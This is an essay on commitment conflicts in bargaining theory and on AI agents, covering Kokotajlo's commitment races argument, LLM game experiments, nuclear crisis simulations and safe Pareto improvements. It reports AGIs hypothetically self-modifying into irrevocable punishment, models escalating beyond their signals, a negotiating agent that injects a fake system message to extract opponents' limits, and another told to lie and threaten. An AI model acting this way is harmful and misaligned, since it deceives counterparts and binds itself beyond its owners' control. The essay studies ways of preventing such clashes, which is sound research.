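With more than two parties, the voting rule can determine whether commitments cause harm. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players declare that they will reject any share below some threshold, and each declaration binds with a fixed probability. If everyone must agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists. Efficient ones exist only if there are few enough players and the declarations are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the other players can reach a deal without someone who demands too much.

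### The clash as a war of attrition

Leaders in a repeated game can usually give up at any time, so they choose between yielding now and holding out a little longer. Economists call this a war of attrition. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) study commitments that wear off at random. The negotiators start with incompatible offers and reach a deal when one commitment lapses. The deal is more equal when commitments lapse faster.

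Players who can yield at any time may hold out for just as long. Suppose both insist in Littman and Stone's version of chicken. Each gets 1 point per round, half a point less than it would get by yielding. Once one yields, it gets 1.5 per round from then on and the other gets 3.5, so winning is worth 2 points per round more than losing. If the players discount later payoffs at 1 per cent per round, that permanent gain is worth 2/0.01 = 200 points today.

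Treat time as continuous, and let λ be the rate at which the opponent gives in. Holding out a little longer costs 0.5 per round and brings an expected gain of 200λ. A player is willing both to hold out and to yield only if the two are equal:

200λ = 0.5, so λ = 0.0025

Each player therefore gives in at a rate of 0.25 per cent per round. A player would certainly hold out if the opponent gave in more often than this, and would yield immediately if the opponent gave in less often. MetaStrategy's random yielding has the same form, but at a fixed rate of 0.005 per cent.

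Since either player can end the clash, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each round and lasts 200 rounds on average. About one clash in 20 lasts more than 600 rounds. Neither player expects to gain from the clash, because the expected losses while it lasts cancel the expected benefit of winning the lead. Each is always willing to yield, so its expected payoff is the 1.5 per round that it could have had by yielding at the start. If they had tossed a coin for the lead, each would have expected 2.5 per round.

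More patient players hold out for longer. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, the average clash lasts 2,000 rounds, because the prize is worth ten times as much. Clashes are shorter when players earn less during them. If both players got 0.5 while insisting, each would give in at a rate of 0.5 per cent and the average clash would fall to 100 rounds. The expected payoff would still be 1.5, because the shorter clash exactly offsets the lower payoff during it.

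Both players in this calculation know the payoffs and each other's strategy. They clash because neither can know when the other will randomly give in. They don't have to clash, however, because there is also an equilibrium in which one player insists forever and the other yields at once.

### A small chance of real stubbornness

Uncertainty about the opponent's type can remove those easier equilibria. When only one player's type is uncertain, that player usually wins. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, presents a theorem by Fudenberg and Levine about a patient player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays one round and knows what happened in the earlier ones. If there is any chance that the patient player is a type that always takes its best commitment action, a normal patient player can imitate that type and earn nearly the leader's payoff.

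In chicken, an opponent yields if it thinks the chance of insistence is above one half. Suppose opponents start with a 1 per cent belief that the long-lived player is truly stubborn. Each time an opponent thinks insistence is less likely than not and then sees it happen, the belief that the player is stubborn more than doubles. This can happen at most six times, because a seventh doubling would take the belief past 100 per cent. A normal player who always insists will therefore meet at most six opponents who resist. *Reputation with Long Run Players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2008) shows that a sufficiently patient player can also get nearly the leader's payoff in games like chicken against a single, equally patient opponent.

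When both players might be stubborn, both can try to lead, but they can't both succeed. Abreu and Gul (2000) studied two bargainers, each of whom might be an obstinate type that never accepts less than a fixed share. Normal bargainers imitate the obstinate ones, which delays agreement. As offers become more frequent, the bargaining approaches a war of attrition with a single equilibrium. Atakan and Ekmekci prove a similar result for repeated games. For games with simultaneous moves, their proof requires that a successful leader gets its best possible payoff and holds the follower to its security level, as in chicken.

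A small chance of stubbornness rules out the equilibrium in which one player is sure to yield at once. If that player didn't yield, the opponent would conclude that it was stubborn and yield instead, so even a normal player would have reason to hold out. If each player in chicken has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, the normal ones yield at the rate of 0.25 per cent calculated above. As the fight goes on, each player grows more convinced that the other is stubborn. After about 1,840 rounds, all normal players have yielded. In one match in 10,000, both players are stubborn and the fight never ends.

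A fixed Bully is such a stubborn type, so a few Bullies in a population can lead smarter algorithms to behave like Bullies too. Most of the resulting clashes will then be between players who could have yielded.

Differences between the players shorten the fight. Suppose player A has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn and player B has a 10 per cent chance. By Atakan and Ekmekci's formulas, A yields at the start 90 per cent of the time, so B expects 3.3 per round and A expects 1.5. The effect is the same if both have a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn but A gets 0.5 instead of 1 while they fight. Two copies of the same algorithm don't differ in these ways, so they should expect the fight to last the full 200 rounds.

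These results depend on the details of the game. Dutta cites Compte and Jehiel (2002), who found that attractive alternatives outside the negotiation can cancel the effect of obstinate types. Reputation can also fail to help players who want the same thing. Wolitzky describes a game in which each of two players gets 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. In some equilibria, two very patient players still get almost nothing. He adds that games with two long-lived reputation builders are not well understood in general.

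### Choosing when to move

In these fights the players start at the same time, but a firm can sometimes choose whether to act early or wait. Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) showed that this choice can produce a leader and a follower without anyone assigning the roles. Van Damme and Hurkens's duopoly is a game of this kind, and identical firms have no obvious way to pick which of them leads.

A firm's inability to act later can determine which firm leads. Miettinen and Perea cite a duopoly model by Ellingsen (1995) in which only one firm can add to its investment later. That firm ends up as the follower because its rival knows it can still adjust.

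People in experiments don't rush to move first as the theory predicts. Huck, Müller and Normann (2002) tested Hamilton and Slutsky's game and found that the leader-follower outcome was very rare. Players often chose the same outputs as in simultaneous play and sometimes colluded. Over time, followers learned to reward restraint and to punish rivals who took advantage of moving first. Punishment can cost the follower less than it costs the leader. In van Damme and Hurkens's duopoly, if the leader produces 6 units and the follower produces 4 instead of 3, the follower's profit falls from 9 to 8, but the leader's falls from 18 to 12. A leader that expects this reaction would earn more, 16, by producing 4 units.

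Chlaß and Miettinen found similar restraint in bargaining over 12 euros. A proposer suggested a division, and if the deal failed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share, and in another both players could. Selfish responders should have demanded 10 euros in both versions. Proposers had no reason to commit, since they could wait to see the responder's demand and match it. But responders asked for about half, and so did proposers when they could commit. In later rounds, players lost almost none of the money when commitment was possible, while responders without that option often rejected small offers, leaving both sides worse off.

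An even split of 12 euros is easy to agree on, and nobody in this experiment had to guess what the other would consider fair. The players also gained experience over several rounds against different partners. Both conditions help people avoid incompatible demands, but either may be missing when two unfamiliar agents bargain over something that is hard to divide.

### The commitment races argument

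In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that highly capable AI systems could lock themselves into incompatible demands because they understand the value of committing first. He calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and doesn't say that disaster is the likely outcome. The argument has four steps.

1. Some agents choose actions purely by their expected consequences. They will threaten others if they expect the threat to work, and they will give in to a credible threat if resisting would cost more, regardless of how the threat came about. Concern for their reputation may restrain them, but not when the stakes are high enough.
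2. Among such agents, whoever commits first can get much more than whoever commits second. In chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.
3. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought the matter through. Together they would gain by learning more first, but any one of them can gain by committing a little earlier.
4. Agents that commit without knowing about each other's commitments may commit to incompatible demands. If they can't undo them, they are stuck with the result.

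Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other's commitments by the time it makes its own, not on clock time. If one agent can predict another's commitment by examining its code or reasoning about its design, that commitment can influence the predicting agent before the two meet. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is greatest in this case, because agents can't bluff an observer that understands how they think.

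He also discusses agents that become "updateless", meaning they stick to the policy they would have chosen before learning certain facts. Adopting this rule is like making many commitments at once, and how good those commitments are depends on how much the agent understood when it adopted the rule.

In his main example, two artificial general intelligences, or AGIs, think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Many years later they meet and end up at war.

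Two reasonable standards of fairness can produce very different divisions. For example, agents A and B must divide 100 units of a resource, and both get nothing if they disagree. A can use all 100 units, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, because this maximises the product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of the most that each could use. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, their demands total 117 units. Each agent thinks the other is bullying it, although both demands follow from respectable theories of fairness.

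This clash could happen even between agents that made their commitments purely for self-defence. It resembles a game between two Godfathers with different targets, except that Godfathers punish one round at a time, whereas Kokotajlo's agents have deliberately made themselves unable to stop.

### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo argues that even a highly intelligent agent may commit to an incompatible demand, because it faces pressure to commit before it has finished thinking. An AGI will weigh the benefit of learning more against the risk of committing too late, so it may commit while it still understands less about the problem than people do. He compares this to a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, although a toddler can't make a binding commitment.

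The strength of this pressure depends on who will see the commitment and when. An early commitment gains nothing unless other agents learn of it before they commit themselves. Two AGIs that develop in isolation and can't predict each other wouldn't know of each other's commitments, so they would have little to gain by hurrying unless they expected to meet other agents that were still undecided.

Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo doubts that this is good evidence that AGIs would avoid them too. He argues that an AGI could make a lasting commitment just by changing its code, and that other agents might find the commitment easier to verify. Some AGIs may also be harder to retaliate against, and they may care less about their reputations if they don't expect to meet many other powerful agents. He adds that people do sometimes fight this way, especially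 where no authority can stop them, and that an AGI should be less likely to do so than people are.

An agent that can rewrite itself to fight forever may also be able to rewrite itself again and stop. The clash would then be a war of attrition, in which either side could limit its losses by giving in. Kokotajlo's worst case requires agents that have removed this option or committed not to use it. Schelling's logic gives them a reason to do so, since a commitment they could easily undo would not persuade anyone.

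According to a third objection, an AGI that falls for the argument to commit immediately would also fall for many other foolish arguments to act before it is too late, and so be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. The bargaining models somewhat support his caution. In Crawford's model and Ellingsen and Miettinen's, players who reason without error still risk making incompatible commitments, because each player's attempt to commit is a best response to the other's.

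An agent that never gave in to threats would remove the reason for making them, so one could also question the first step. But refusing to give in is itself a commitment, and the agent has to decide in advance which demands count as threats. The AGIs in Kokotajlo's example made this kind of commitment. They would have been safe if they had used the same standard, as the people dividing 12 euros mostly did, or if each had made its refusal conditional on the standard the other had adopted.

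## Do AI agents run into commitment conflicts, and what could prevent them?

In some experiments, language models stick to incompatible demands even when one of them would gain by giving way. But in the games and negotiations tested so far, an agent could usually change its mind at the next move, so the results don't show whether agents would bind themselves permanently, as the commitment races argument supposes.

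### Football or ballet

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play battle of the sexes against each other and against simple programs. In their version, a couple chooses between football and ballet. A player gets 10 points if both go to its favourite, 7 if both go to the other's favourite and 0 if they go to different events. A match lasted ten rounds, and before each round the model read the rules and a record of earlier play. The strongest model was GPT-4. All five models are long out of date, so the results are historical.

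GPT-4 sometimes behaved like Bully. When it preferred ballet and met a program that always chose football, it chose ballet in all ten rounds, and both players got nothing. When it preferred football and met a program that always chose ballet, it gave way in six of ten rounds. The two matches differ only in how the instructions labelled and ordered the options, so the wording may have determined whether GPT-4 led or followed. This evidence is weak, because each figure probably comes from a single match.

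Two copies of GPT-4 chose the same event in six rounds out of ten. The published rates are consistent with a match in which the copy that preferred ballet always chose it and the other joined it six times, which would have earned them 60 and 42 points. Each could have earned 85 if they had taken turns from the start.

People often take turns in this game, so the researchers also tested a program that alternated between the two events. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite and met the program only half the time, even though it correctly predicted the program's next move from the fifth round on when asked. When the researchers had it make this prediction before each choice, it began to alternate too. In matches with 195 people, GPT-4 also coordinated more often when it predicted the other player's move first.

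In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 punished more harshly than Godfather. After one defection by the other player, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even with a program that cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving when told that the other player could make mistakes.

Later models differed widely in battle of the sexes. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the match, Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large fell in between. Letting agents exchange messages didn't reliably help. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that in English and Arabic, Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without messages, especially when they played only once. That comparison used a reduced number of runs, and newer models have replaced all the models named here.

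### A tournament of negotiators

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a round-robin tournament much like the ones for Bully and Godfather. Nearly 200 entrants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and outdated model. The agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. In the last two, they could trade one issue against another. They could also walk away, and a little under a third of the negotiations ended without a deal.

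Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). The table applies the researchers' estimates to an agent whose score on one trait rises from 0 to 100 while the other stays at 0.

| | More warmth | More dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal on the chair | 55% to 73% | 55%, no change |
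| Agent's points, all contract negotiations | +259 | +29 (could be chance) |
| Agent's points, contract negotiations that reached a deal | −61 | +41 |

An agent with 0 on both traits averaged about 1,800 points when it reached a contract deal, so dominance added only about 2 per cent. Warm agents conceded a little in each deal but gained far more by reaching deals at all.

On average, dominance had no measurable effect on whether the parties agreed. This doesn't show what happens when two dominant agents meet, because each estimate uses only one negotiator's traits. Dominant agents could have agreed less often with each other and more often with pliable opponents, with the two effects cancelling out.

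Later accounts of the tournament link aggression more closely to failure. The revised abstract of *Advancing AI Negotiations* links dominance to longer conversations, and longer conversations to impasses. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to lie, threaten and never back down. Its counterparts routinely walked away, and it claimed little.

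That agent scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. "Therapist 2.0", an agent that did well, was nearly as dominant at 85 but scored 95 for warmth. By the 2025 estimates, the cold agent would reach a deal over a chair 55 per cent of the time and Therapist 2.0 would do so 72 per cent of the time, with almost all of the difference due to warmth. The counterparts may therefore have objected more to hostility than to high demands.

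Even so, the agents of the 157 entrants who took part in both the practice round and the final moved in the wrong direction, becoming more dominant and less warm after the entrants saw how they compared with others. The researchers suggest that competitive pressure caused the change. If designers expect toughness to win, most agents can end up as leaders even when leading doesn't help them.

### Newer models in bargaining and crises

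Recent bargaining results give some reason to doubt that AI agents will clash much. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models and found that more capable agents produced more joint value. But the stronger agents also took more from weaker ones.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and some purpose-built statistical agents. The language models bargained conservatively. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, yet they earned the most. Like Bully's high averages, this result probably depends on having opponents who accommodate, and it is weak evidence of how the aggressive agents would do if everyone used them.

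Several test batteries now include chicken. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses an ordinary version, a version with a larger penalty for crashing, and a game in which two players demand shares of 100 tokens and get nothing if the demands exceed 100. Its main result is that models from different companies and generations behave similarly when competing but not when cooperating. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) also includes chicken among its five games. If developers choose models by their scores in such tests, the mix of opponents matters as much as it did for Bully.

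Crisis simulations give the most worrying results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of its games, Gemini in 71 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 62 per cent. The models' makers have since released newer ones.

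Payne compared what Claude signalled with what it then did. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. Exceeding a signal wastes much of the value of a threat, because an opponent can't yield to a threat it hasn't heard. The opponent also learns to expect worse than the next signal suggests.

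Nobody could be hurt in these simulations, and the instructions shaped the characters, describing one leader as "unpredictable". A model may escalate because it treats the exercise as a drama. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that Payne ran every simulation in English, and asks whether models show more restraint in other languages. It also cites two 2024 studies, by Lamparth and colleagues and by Rivera and colleagues, that found aggressive or escalatory tendencies in earlier models, so the escalation isn't limited to one set-up.

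### How advanced agents differ from tournament entrants

Advanced agents might be able to talk to each other, read each other's code and leave the game, none of which Bully and its rivals could do. They would also differ from tournament entrants in how often they meet their own copies and how much they stand to lose.

Communication should make clashes somewhat less likely, since two agents that want to avoid one can agree on who yields. But agents can also use messages to threaten each other, and a promise to yield isn't binding. The Llama 4 results suggest that current agents don't always use messages well, even friendly ones.

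Verifying commitments can prevent conflicts, because an agent that sees the other's commitment in time can yield. It can also make conflicts more likely by giving agents more reason to commit early, as in the commitment races argument.

It is still hard to verify how a language model will behave, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers and on instructions that its owner can change at any time. But an agent may reveal its intentions more easily than its owner would like. In Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, an agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its counterparts what looked like a system message, asking them to list their offers from opening to final. Many language models follow such instructions. A leader that learns the other side's limit can demand exactly that much, which avoids an impasse but leaves the other side with almost nothing.

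Copies could matter far more for AI agents than in the tournaments, where Bully faced only one copy of itself. Suppose 60 per cent of all agents run on one company's model and the rest are followers. If the company's agents all insist in chicken, they average 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 3.5 = 2.0. If they all follow, they average 2.5. A single agent would still earn slightly more by leading, because 60 per cent is below the break-even share of two thirds. But the company decides for all its agents at once, so it does better by making them followers.

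This gives large developers, unlike individual users, a reason to prevent clashes. They can do so only if they control how the agents bargain. All the agents in the negotiation tournament ran on the same model, but almost a third of their negotiations failed because the entrants had given them different instructions.

High stakes in a single encounter may make agents more careful. In the mixed equilibrium of chicken, each player insists just often enough to leave the other indifferent. Let L be the payoff from a clash and keep the other payoffs at 3, 3.5 and 1.5. Insisting gains 0.5 if the other player yields and loses 1.5 − L if it doesn't, so each insists with probability

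x = 0.5 / (2 − L)

When L falls from 1 to −8, each player insists 5 per cent of the time instead of half, and clashes fall from one encounter in four to one in 400. The average payoff rises from 2.25 to 2.93 because the worse outcome of a clash makes both players insist less often.

But the learners that gave way to Bully had thousands of rounds to learn that it wouldn't yield, while a player in a single encounter has no earlier rounds to learn from. An agent that misjudges its opponent in a one-off crisis suffers the full consequences of the mistake. One-off stakes therefore make clashes rarer among agents that reason well, but far more harmful among agents that don't.

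Being able to revise a commitment shortens clashes. Owners can change an agent's instructions or replace it, and the negotiating agents could leave. Bully can't change its strategy or quit the game. But a leader can gain by giving up this protection, as Schelling's union officials did.

Together, these differences favour the sceptics for the agents that companies use now. These agents mostly bargain cautiously, their owners can overrule them, and each side usually loses only the deal if a negotiation fails. The concern is about agents that can make lasting commitments, act faster than their owners can intervene and fight over something that can't be replaced. None of the experiments above tested that combination, but they did show two things that could contribute to it: agents that notice a better response without adopting it, and designers who choose toughness under competition. Agents could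 also clash more often as large companies adopt them. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan.

### Conventions and coin tosses

The simplest remedy is a rule that both players already know. Drivers at a crossroads avoid conflict because one has a green light and the other a red, and each does best to obey the signal as long as the other does. In chicken, a coin toss could decide which player insists, giving each an average payoff of 2.5.

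A device can do better by telling each player only its own part. Suppose it picks one of three instructions with equal probability: both yield, only player A insists, or only player B insists. A player told to insist knows that the other will yield, so it obeys and gets 3.5. A player told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or insist. Yielding then earns an average of (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25, and insisting earns the same, (3.5 + 1)/2, so the player gains nothing by disobeying. Each player averages 2.67. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

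Agents could use a public random number to decide which one yields, or a fixed rule such as "the agent that made contact first yields". Copies of one model need a method like this to avoid making the same choice, as the two copies of AIξ did in chicken. The two GPT-4 copies may have had a crude rule of this kind by accident, if the labels in their instructions led one to insist and the other to give way.

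A coin toss can't help agents that have committed before they see it. The players may also disagree about which device to use, and then the conflict is over that choice. An agent that expects to win a fight four times in five has no reason to accept a fair coin, and two agents may both expect that. A convention works only among agents that share it. If one company's agents yield to whoever made contact first and another's yield to whoever made contact second, agents from the two companies will clash in half of their encounters and both yield in the rest.

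### Commitments with conditions

An agent can also make its commitment depend on the other agent's. Suppose two owners each submit a program to play chicken once, and each program can read the other's text. One owner submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, yield. Otherwise insist." If the other owner submits the same text, both programs yield and each owner gets 3. An owner who submits anything else faces an opponent that insists, and gets at most 1.5. So neither owner would gain by changing programs, although in ordinary chicken each would gain by insisting against an opponent that yields.

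The rule is fragile because it requires the two programs to have identical text. If one owner adds a comment or writes the same rule in another programming language, both programs insist and the owners get 1 each, the same result a fixed Bully gets.

Programs can instead predict what the other will do, but then each may have to predict a prediction of itself, and the calculation never ends. Each program can avoid this by yielding unconditionally in, say, 5 per cent of cases, and otherwise simulating the other and copying its move. The chain of simulations then stops after about 20 steps on average. Two such programs always yield to each other, even if their code differs, because the chain can end only in a program that yields. Against a fixed Bully, such a program still insists 95 per cent of the time.

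In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) add a second stage called renegotiation. Each program starts from a default, such as insisting. If another outcome would be better for both owners than the one the defaults lead to, the programs switch to it, provided both contain a suitable rule. Two programs that would both have insisted might both yield instead. Each owner can still keep a tough default against opponents that won't renegotiate.

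The two sides must still accept the same improvement. If a clash gives each owner a payoff of 1, both would gain from an outcome that gives them 3 each, but both would also gain if one got 3.5 and the other 1.5. If each program accepts only the division that favours its owner, the programs are back in the original conflict. Agents built on language models add another difficulty, because reading an agent's code may reveal little about what it will do.

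### Making a clash cheaper

Two owners with binding contracts may still be unable to agree that both agents will yield. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains that the owners may disagree about what would happen without a contract. If each owner in chicken expects its own agent to win 3.5 points without one, each will refuse any agreement that gives it less. Together they would need 7 points, but the game never yields more than 6 in total.

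A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute by changing what the outcomes are worth without changing who gets which role. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the players would have played. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of a friend who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play tomorrow. The friend can't predict how either game will go, but the choice is still easy if Alice and Bob would play both games in the same way and every outcome of one is at least as good as the matching outcome of the other.

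Oesterheld and Conitzer, who introduced the idea, had owners send agents to play a game with altered payoffs. In chicken, suppose a clash normally means a long fight that leaves each owner with 1. The owners could arrange for a shorter fight that leaves each with 1.4, and instruct their agents to treat it as if it were worth only 1.

| Outcome | Owners get at present | Agents act as if it were worth | Owners get under the new arrangement |
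|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One insists | 3.5 and 1.5 | 3.5 and 1.5 | 3.5 and 1.5 |
| Both insist | 1 each | 1 each | 1.4 each |

The agents face the same choice as before, so an agent that would have yielded still yields. If they would have clashed a quarter of the time, they still do, and each owner gains 0.1 on average. If they would never have clashed, neither owner gains or loses. The owners don't have to agree on how often their agents would clash.

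The instruction to the agents is essential. If they acted on the real payoff of 1.4, the earlier formula gives x = 0.5/0.6, so each would insist five times in six. They would clash 69 per cent of the time, and the owners' average payoff would fall from 2.25 to 1.75. Making a clash less damaging can therefore leave both sides worse off unless the agents are still deterred from clashing.

Each owner also has to trust that the other's agent will act as agreed. Because a clash now does less harm, an owner could gain by secretly telling its agent to insist more, provided the other agent didn't know. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments the parties can verify only afterwards. This is a weaker requirement than reading an agent's code in advance, but in a one-off conflict it deters cheating only if the cheater has something to lose when the others find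 out.

All these results also assume that players treat two games with the same structure alike. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* makes this assumption explicit, but it may be wrong for language models. GPT-4 insisted in one version of battle of the sexes and often gave way in another that differed only in its labels and their order. An agent that reacts to the words "short fight" may play differently than it would have with a long one.

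### Insurance against a clash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld look at cases in which the players know and care about their real payoffs, so nobody can tell them to pretend their payoffs are different. The players first play a "token game", in which each announces a move that has no direct effect. A prior commitment then determines what they actually do for each pair of announcements. The players will treat the token game like the original only if its payoffs have the same structure. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant preserves that structure, because it leaves the player's preferences unchanged, even between gambles.

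In chicken, this is impossible with the game's own payoffs. Mutual yielding already gives the highest total, so neither player's payoff there can rise without the other's falling. The two lopsided outcomes then fix the rest of the scale, and the payoff for a clash has to stay at 1. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider three further abilities: destroying some of one's own payoff, paying the other player, and paying or being paid by an outsider. Only the outsider helps in this game, acting as a kind of insurer. Each payoff in the table is 0.8 times the original plus 0.7.

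| Announcements | Original payoffs | New payoffs | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3 each | 3.1 each | pays 0.2 |
| One insists | 3.5 and 1.5 | 3.5 and 1.9 | pays 0.4 |
| Both insist | 1 each | 1.5 each | receives 3 |

When both players announce that they insist, the commitment makes them both yield. Each then receives 3 and pays half of it to the insurer. No outcome is worse for either player than the original one, and most are better. If all four pairs of moves are equally likely, each player's average rises from 2.25 to 2.5, and the insurer makes 0.5 per encounter.

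The insurer, unlike the players, has to predict how often they would clash. If one player always insists and the other always yields, the insurer loses 0.4 every time. If the players never both yield, the insurer breaks even only when they clash in about 12 per cent of encounters. The players could also secretly agree to avoid clashes and collect the payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld report that their methods did substantially better than earlier ones in experiments, but the agents must still sign the contract before either has committed to insisting in the original game.
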